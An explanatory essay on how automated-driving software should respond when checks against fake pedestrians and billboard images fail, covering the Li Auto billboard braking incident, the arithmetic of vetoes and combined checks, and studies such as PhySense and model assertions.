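A car can pass the American pedestrian tests without knowing whether a figure is alive. It has to brake when a solid, person-shaped object is in its path or about to enter it. Detecting such an object is a narrower task than telling whether the figure is real, and the car can do much of it using depth and position.

A projected pedestrian is not a solid object in the car's path, because there is only road surface where the figure appears to stand. A mannequin in a shop window is solid but outside the car's path. If someone puts the mannequin in the road, the car should stop, as it does for a test dummy, so it doesn't need to tell a mannequin from a person standing still.

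The printed actor is solid only because the bus is, so the car has to avoid the bus but has no reason to predict that the actor will step off it. A cardboard cut-out in the lane is harder to classify because it is a separate object but almost flat. Stopping for it would not hurt a carmaker's results in the American tests, and is probably the right response to an unknown object in the road.

The man leaning against the bus remains a problem even for this narrower question.

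## What a system should do when a check fails

In spring 2024 a Li Auto L9, a large Chinese SUV, braked to a stop on a motorway in Hubei province because its software mistook vans pictured on an overhead billboard for real vehicles. The driver said another car then hit his from behind. Carscoops' *Chinese SUV Duped By Billboard Brakes For Fake Crash, Causes Real Accident* reports that the L9 was travelling at 77 km/h before it braked.

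Li Auto's software had already made the same mistake with a picture of a person. The Chinese newspaper 海峡都市报 reported in *误把广告牌当真车 高速紧急刹车致后车追尾* (2024) that an L7 made an emergency stop in May 2023 for a billboard showing the sprinter Su Bingtian.

The English-language reports are unreliable on the L9's sensors. Carscoops and CarExpert wrote that the car had lidar, but Li Auto's customer service told the Chinese newspaper that it was an L9 Pro, which detects obstacles ahead with cameras and radar. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* also notes that cheaper versions of the L9 lack lidar. So the crash isn't evidence that a billboard can fool a car with lidar. CarExpert wrote that there were no reports of injuries, but the newspaper described light injuries to the driver's hand and face. The police held him fully responsible for the collision.

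The footage was public by 10 May 2024, according to a post reproduced by The Autopian. Four days later, Yicai's *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says* reported that the company had investigated and blamed its own driving system. Li Auto promised to improve the software, but it does not appear to have published what it changed, or any test in which an updated car drove past the same billboard without braking.

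An engineer who develops automated driving told the Chinese newspaper that such errors are fairly common. He said a system could exclude some of them by checking the height of an object's lowest point above the road. This is the ground-contact check, and on a flat road it should easily reject vans on an overhead billboard. But if the road starts to climb by 2 percent just in front of the car, the wheels of a real van stopped 80 m ahead are 1.6 m above the plane that the check assumes. That is higher than the camera in the bus example, so the real van fails the check too. Whether the car then hits the van depends on what the software does when a check fails.

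### Four possible responses

The software can veto the detection, lower its confidence score, brake gently while it gathers more evidence, or brake as usual and save the case for engineers. Each response has a different cost when the check is right and when it is wrong:

| Response | If the figure is a picture | If the figure is real |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The car drives on | The car may hit the person at full speed |
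| Lower confidence | The car may still brake | The car may brake late or not at all |
| Gentle braking | The car slows a little | The car has less distance left for hard braking |
| Normal braking and a log entry | The car stops needlessly | The car brakes as it would without the check |

Lowering the confidence score after a failed check can make the car ignore a real pedestrian while still braking for a picture of one. Suppose the car brakes for pedestrians with a score above 0.5, and a failed check subtracts 0.3. A sharp, well-lit poster with a score of 0.95 drops to 0.65, so the car still brakes for it. A woman at dusk who also fails the check drops from 0.6 to 0.3, so the car ignores her, just as it would if the failed check had rejected the detection outright.

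A better method is to estimate the chance that a rejected figure is real. Suppose a check rejects 90 percent of depictions and 1 percent of real people. Among the same 1,000 real pedestrians and 20 depictions, it rejects 18 depictions and 10 people, so a rejected figure still has a 36 percent chance of being real. If missing a person is as bad as a hundred needless stops, the car should brake whenever that chance is above 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. With these numbers, the car should still brake for a figure that fails the check.

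### Braking gently while checking

Braking gently while the figure is still unidentified gives the system more time to check it. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a figure 20 m ahead has 0.57 seconds before it must brake at 8 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it slows by 2 metres per second squared during the check, it has 0.81 seconds, which is long enough to look for a single step with a gait test. If the figure turns out to be a picture, the car has slowed by about 6 km/h, roughly as much as the Tesla did for the projected pedestrian. Braking this mild would also stay below the limit in the American tests for needless braking.

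Gentle braking gains much less time when the figure is close. At 15 m, it extends the available time from 0.21 to only 0.29 seconds. On a wet road it may gain none, because a car that can slow by only 5 metres per second squared needs 19.3 m to stop from 50 km/h.

The software should also brake hard if the evidence is still unclear at the last moment when hard braking can prevent a collision. The car will then sometimes stop for a poster on a stationary bus, which no motion check can identify as a picture. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, did not brake during its one-second pause.

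Gentle braking would probably have suited the L9, because objects on a motorway come into view early. Suppose the bottom of the billboard was 6 m above a flat road and the software detected the vans from 80 m away. The car needed about 29 m to stop from 77 km/h, so it had 2.4 seconds before it would have to brake hard. After one second of gentle braking, it would have slowed to 70 km/h and been 60 m away. The vans on the billboard would have moved up by about 19 pixels in the camera image, whereas the wheels of a real van on the road would have moved down by about 6. The real van on the hill would have barely moved vertically, because its wheels are nearly level with the camera. Tracking the vans for one second could therefore correct the mistake that the ground-contact check makes on the hill.

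### Combining two checks

A system can also require more than one failed check before it discards anything. Suppose two checks each reject 90 percent of depictions and 1 percent of real people, and their errors are independent. If either check can veto a detection, a depiction survives only by passing both:

depictions rejected = 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99 percent

real people rejected = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99 percent

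If the system discards a detection only when both checks reject it:

depictions rejected = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent

real people rejected = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 percent

For 1,000 pedestrians and 20 depictions, that gives:

| Rule | Depictions rejected | Real people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 18 | 10 |
| Either check can veto | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Both checks must fail | 16.2 | 0.1 |

Letting either check veto a detection removes about two more pictures and about ten more people than using one check alone. Requiring both checks to fail removes about two fewer pictures than one check alone but keeps nearly all the people. A figure that fails both checks has a 0.6 percent chance of being real, which is below the 1 percent threshold for braking, so on these assumptions this veto does more good than harm, unlike the other two rules.

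### Errors with a common cause

The result depends on the checks being independent, but checks on pedestrians often fail for the same reason. In the earlier examples, the man whose legs were hidden behind a parked car failed both the size check and the speed limit of 3 metres per second, because both used a distance inferred from his feet.

Suppose such obstructions affect 2 percent of pedestrians. Each check rejects 40 percent of these people and about 0.2 percent of everyone else, so its overall error rate is still 1 percent. Even if the errors are otherwise independent, both checks together now reject

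0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002 × 0.002 ≈ 0.32 percent

of real people. That is 32 times as many as the simple multiplication predicted. Among 1,000 pedestrians, the system would discard about three people to avoid 16 needless stops, which is far too many.

A very weak connection is enough to cause trouble. For two checks with the same error rate p, and a correlation ρ between their errors:

real people rejected by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

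Avoiding 16.2 stops justifies losing at most 0.162 people per 1,000. With p at 1 percent, the veto exceeds that limit once the correlation is above about 0.006. In the example with hidden legs, the correlation is about 0.3. Engineers therefore have to measure how often both checks reject the same real person. To show with 95 percent confidence that this rate is below the limit of about one in 6,200, they would need to test about 18,500 independent pedestrians with no joint rejections.

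Darkness can also make two checks fail together. Stereo depth and a gait test both need visible detail, and a woman in a dark coat on an unlit road may give them very little. She may look flat if the stereo software smooths over the missing measurements, and the gait test may find no steps. Measuring depth with lidar would remove this shared dependence on outside light, because lidar supplies its own. For the man behind the parked car, it would be better to pair the size check with a flatness check on his visible upper body than with a speed limit, because the flatness check does not need his feet.

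It also helps if a check can return no result. If both checks returned no result whenever the feet were hidden, and other errors were independent, the joint rejection rate in the example would fall to about 0.0004 percent. But the system would then keep every poster whose lower edge is out of sight, and it would need a reliable way to recognise hidden feet.

### PhySense: four cues in one model

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, tested a system that weighs several cues together. They designed it to correct a detector that an attacker has misled with a printed patch, a screen or a projection. PhySense begins by estimating a three-dimensional box around each object from camera images, and from the box's movement it calculates speed and acceleration. It then uses four cues:

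- Size: how common the box's length, width and height are among known objects of each class.
- Texture: fine surface patterns in eight small, randomly chosen regions of the object.
- Behaviour: movements such as turning or changing lanes, which a neural network recognises over time. Hand-written rules exclude behaviours that contradict the measured speed or position.
- Interactions: the object's effect on others, such as a car that follows it at a steady distance. Hand-written rules identify 25 types.

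PhySense combines the cues with a conditional random field, a model that scores possible labels for all the objects in a scene together. Like the network that combines the cues in GhostBusters, the model learns how much each cue should count, and the weights differ between classes. If the model's best label for an object differs from the detector's, PhySense treats the detection as an error and proposes the model's label. The software can then keep tracking the object under the new label, whereas a veto would delete it.

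Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on almost 54,000 short videos of single objects, from two collections of real driving footage and a simulator. It noticed more than 99 percent of the labels that the attacks had changed and restored the right one in at least 98 percent of cases. When they removed one cue at a time and retrained the model, the share of correctly restored labels fell sharply:

| Cue removed | Labels restored correctly |
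|---|---|
| None | 98.3 percent |
| Interactions | 88.6 percent |
| Texture | 87.0 percent |
| Behaviour | 83.3 percent |
| Size | 70.2 percent |

This is good evidence that the cues complement each other. The average running time was 0.037 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels half a metre in that time. However, the behaviour cue also needs several frames of history.

The false alarms are a bigger problem. On the simulator and one of the real collections, PhySense gave the wrong label to about 5 percent of the objects that the detector had classified correctly. On the other collection it made no such errors. Most of its mistakes were confusions between cars and trucks, which rarely matter to a driver, but the study gives no separate rate for pedestrians. In the same comparison, PercepGuard raised false alarms for 23 percent of objects, compared with the 5 percent that its own developers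 reported. Yu and colleagues explain that PercepGuard had learned from boxes that the attacks had distorted, which biased it towards classifying other objects as vehicles. (Their table also lists a false negative rate above 5 percent for one collection, which is hard to reconcile with the detection rate of over 99 percent.)

PhySense also performed similarly on attacks on real vehicles recorded with the cameras of a Tesla Model 3, with a slight drop when passing traffic hid the target. Attackers who knew about PhySense had limited success. Twelve percent of the patterns designed to disrupt its texture and behaviour cues got past it at least once.

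None of these experiments tested a picture of a person on a bus. The attacked objects were real vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, so their size and movement still matched the right class. With a printed actor, the detected object is the picture itself. PhySense estimates three-dimensional boxes from camera images, so it may give the actor the size and depth of a real man, as single-image depth networks often do. His movement with the bus could still reveal the mistake, but PhySense has no class for pictures, so at best it could relabel him as part of a vehicle.

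### Using checks to find training data

The fourth response, normal braking with a log entry, adds no missed pedestrians, because a failed check doesn't affect the car's behaviour. In the example with one check, an annotator who reviews the 28 rejected figures finds 18 depictions and 10 real people. Depictions make up 64 percent of these figures but only 2 percent of all detections, so the annotator finds them about 33 times as fast. The check's 10 errors add only a few minutes of work.

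*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) develops this use of checks in detail. A model assertion is a short function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious a suspected error is, with zero meaning that it found none. The Stanford team wrote assertions for driving footage, traffic video, television news and heart recordings. One detected cars that briefly vanished and reappeared, another detected three vehicle boxes that overlapped heavily, and a third compared the boxes from a camera with those from lidar.

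Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. The researchers inspected a sample of 50 flagged examples for each assertion by hand and found that 88 to 100 percent contained a real error by the model. That is accurate enough for choosing images to review, but it is little evidence that the assertions are suitable for a veto. Even if all 50 sampled flags were correct, about 6 percent of all flags could still be wrong, and the driving test covered only vehicles.

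The assertions also found errors with high confidence scores. In the traffic video, some errors scored higher than 94 percent of all boxes. A common way to choose training images is to pick the ones the model is least certain about, but that method would miss a sharp poster of an actor with a score of 0.95.

Kang and colleagues used the flagged frames for training in two ways. In one, an algorithm chose which frames people would label. It first drew frames evenly from all the assertions. After each round of training, it drew more from the assertions whose alarms had fallen most, but still chose a quarter of the frames by picking assertions at random. On the traffic video, the detector reached a target accuracy with 40 percent fewer labels than when the team chose frames at random or by uncertainty. They ran each trial only twice because labels were expensive, so the exact saving is uncertain.

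In the other, the software corrected the labels itself. If the detector missed a car for one frame, for example, the software inferred the car's box from the frames on either side. Training on 1,000 extra frames, three quarters of which had triggered the flicker assertion, raised the detector's score on traffic video from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100. On driving footage, where the software took the missing boxes from lidar, the score rose from 10.6 to 14.1.

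Automatic labels would be riskier for pictures of people. If a containment rule labelled every figure inside a bus's outline as a depiction, it would also mislabel some children standing in front of buses. A detector trained on those labels would learn the same mistake, and removing the rule later would not correct it. People should therefore confirm the labels before engineers use them to train a detector on depictions.

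The published assertions would also miss most posters. A poster doesn't flicker, and the sample code for comparing sensors flags lidar boxes that have no matching camera box. An actor printed on a bus causes the opposite disagreement, since the camera detects a person where lidar detects only a bus. Reversing the comparison would not be enough, because the lidar's box around the bus overlaps the camera's box around the actor and would count as a match. The code would also have to compare the boxes' classes.

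Kang and colleagues had not thoroughly tested their assertions in real time and warn that the extra computation could delay a car's reactions. Running the same assertions on recorded drives avoids that problem.

### What manufacturers have disclosed

Li Auto has described retraining a detector after a similar error. Pandaily's *Li Auto Responds to the Vehicle Detects Pedestrians in Unmanned Cemetery* reports that a driver posted a video in January 2023 in which the car's screen showed someone chasing it. Pandaily's *Visual Perception Bug Found in Li Auto’s L8 Pro* quotes the company's explanation that headlights had formed a halo in water droplets on the rear camera. Li Auto said it had added labelled images of such halos as negative examples and expected to include the new algorithm in its next software update. It also said the error affected only the display, not the control of the car.

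Retraining of this kind covers errors that somebody has already noticed. Two months later, another Li Auto car displayed pedestrians in an empty cemetery, and the cause may not have been halos from headlights behind the car. Regulators also depend heavily on what people report. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 69 reports for an investigation that ran from September 2023 to December 2024. Automatic logs of failed checks could reveal cases that drivers didn't report.

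A recall leaves a clearer public record than a promise to a reporter, but that record may lack technical detail. OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025) describes how Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars in China because their motorway assistant might fail to recognise or respond to extreme situations. To address this, Xiaomi sent the cars a software update, but the summary includes no test of the new software.

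Some manufacturers now use an end-to-end model, a large network that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. This network doesn't have to produce a labelled box for each pedestrian, so a check may have no detection to veto. Engineers can still run a separate detector with its own checks beside the network, or apply rules to the path the network proposes.

In May 2025, Li Auto announced that AD Pro, the cheaper version of its driving system, would come with lidar and software that can combine lidar and camera data, according to 环球网's *理想L系列智能焕新版发布* (2025), a Chinese news report. The company said that the system could stop from 120 km/h at night for a crashed car, and that it used a "super alignment" mechanism to make its end-to-end model comply with traffic law and ethical norms. These are the manufacturer's own claims, without independent measurements.

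The lidar could help with a billboard like the one in Hubei if the software uses it to test whether the pictured object has depth or stands on the road. Making the model obey traffic law would not help, because the rules about pedestrians only cover how a car treats people it has already recognised. A car that mistakes a man's picture on a bus for a pedestrian and stops is following those rules.
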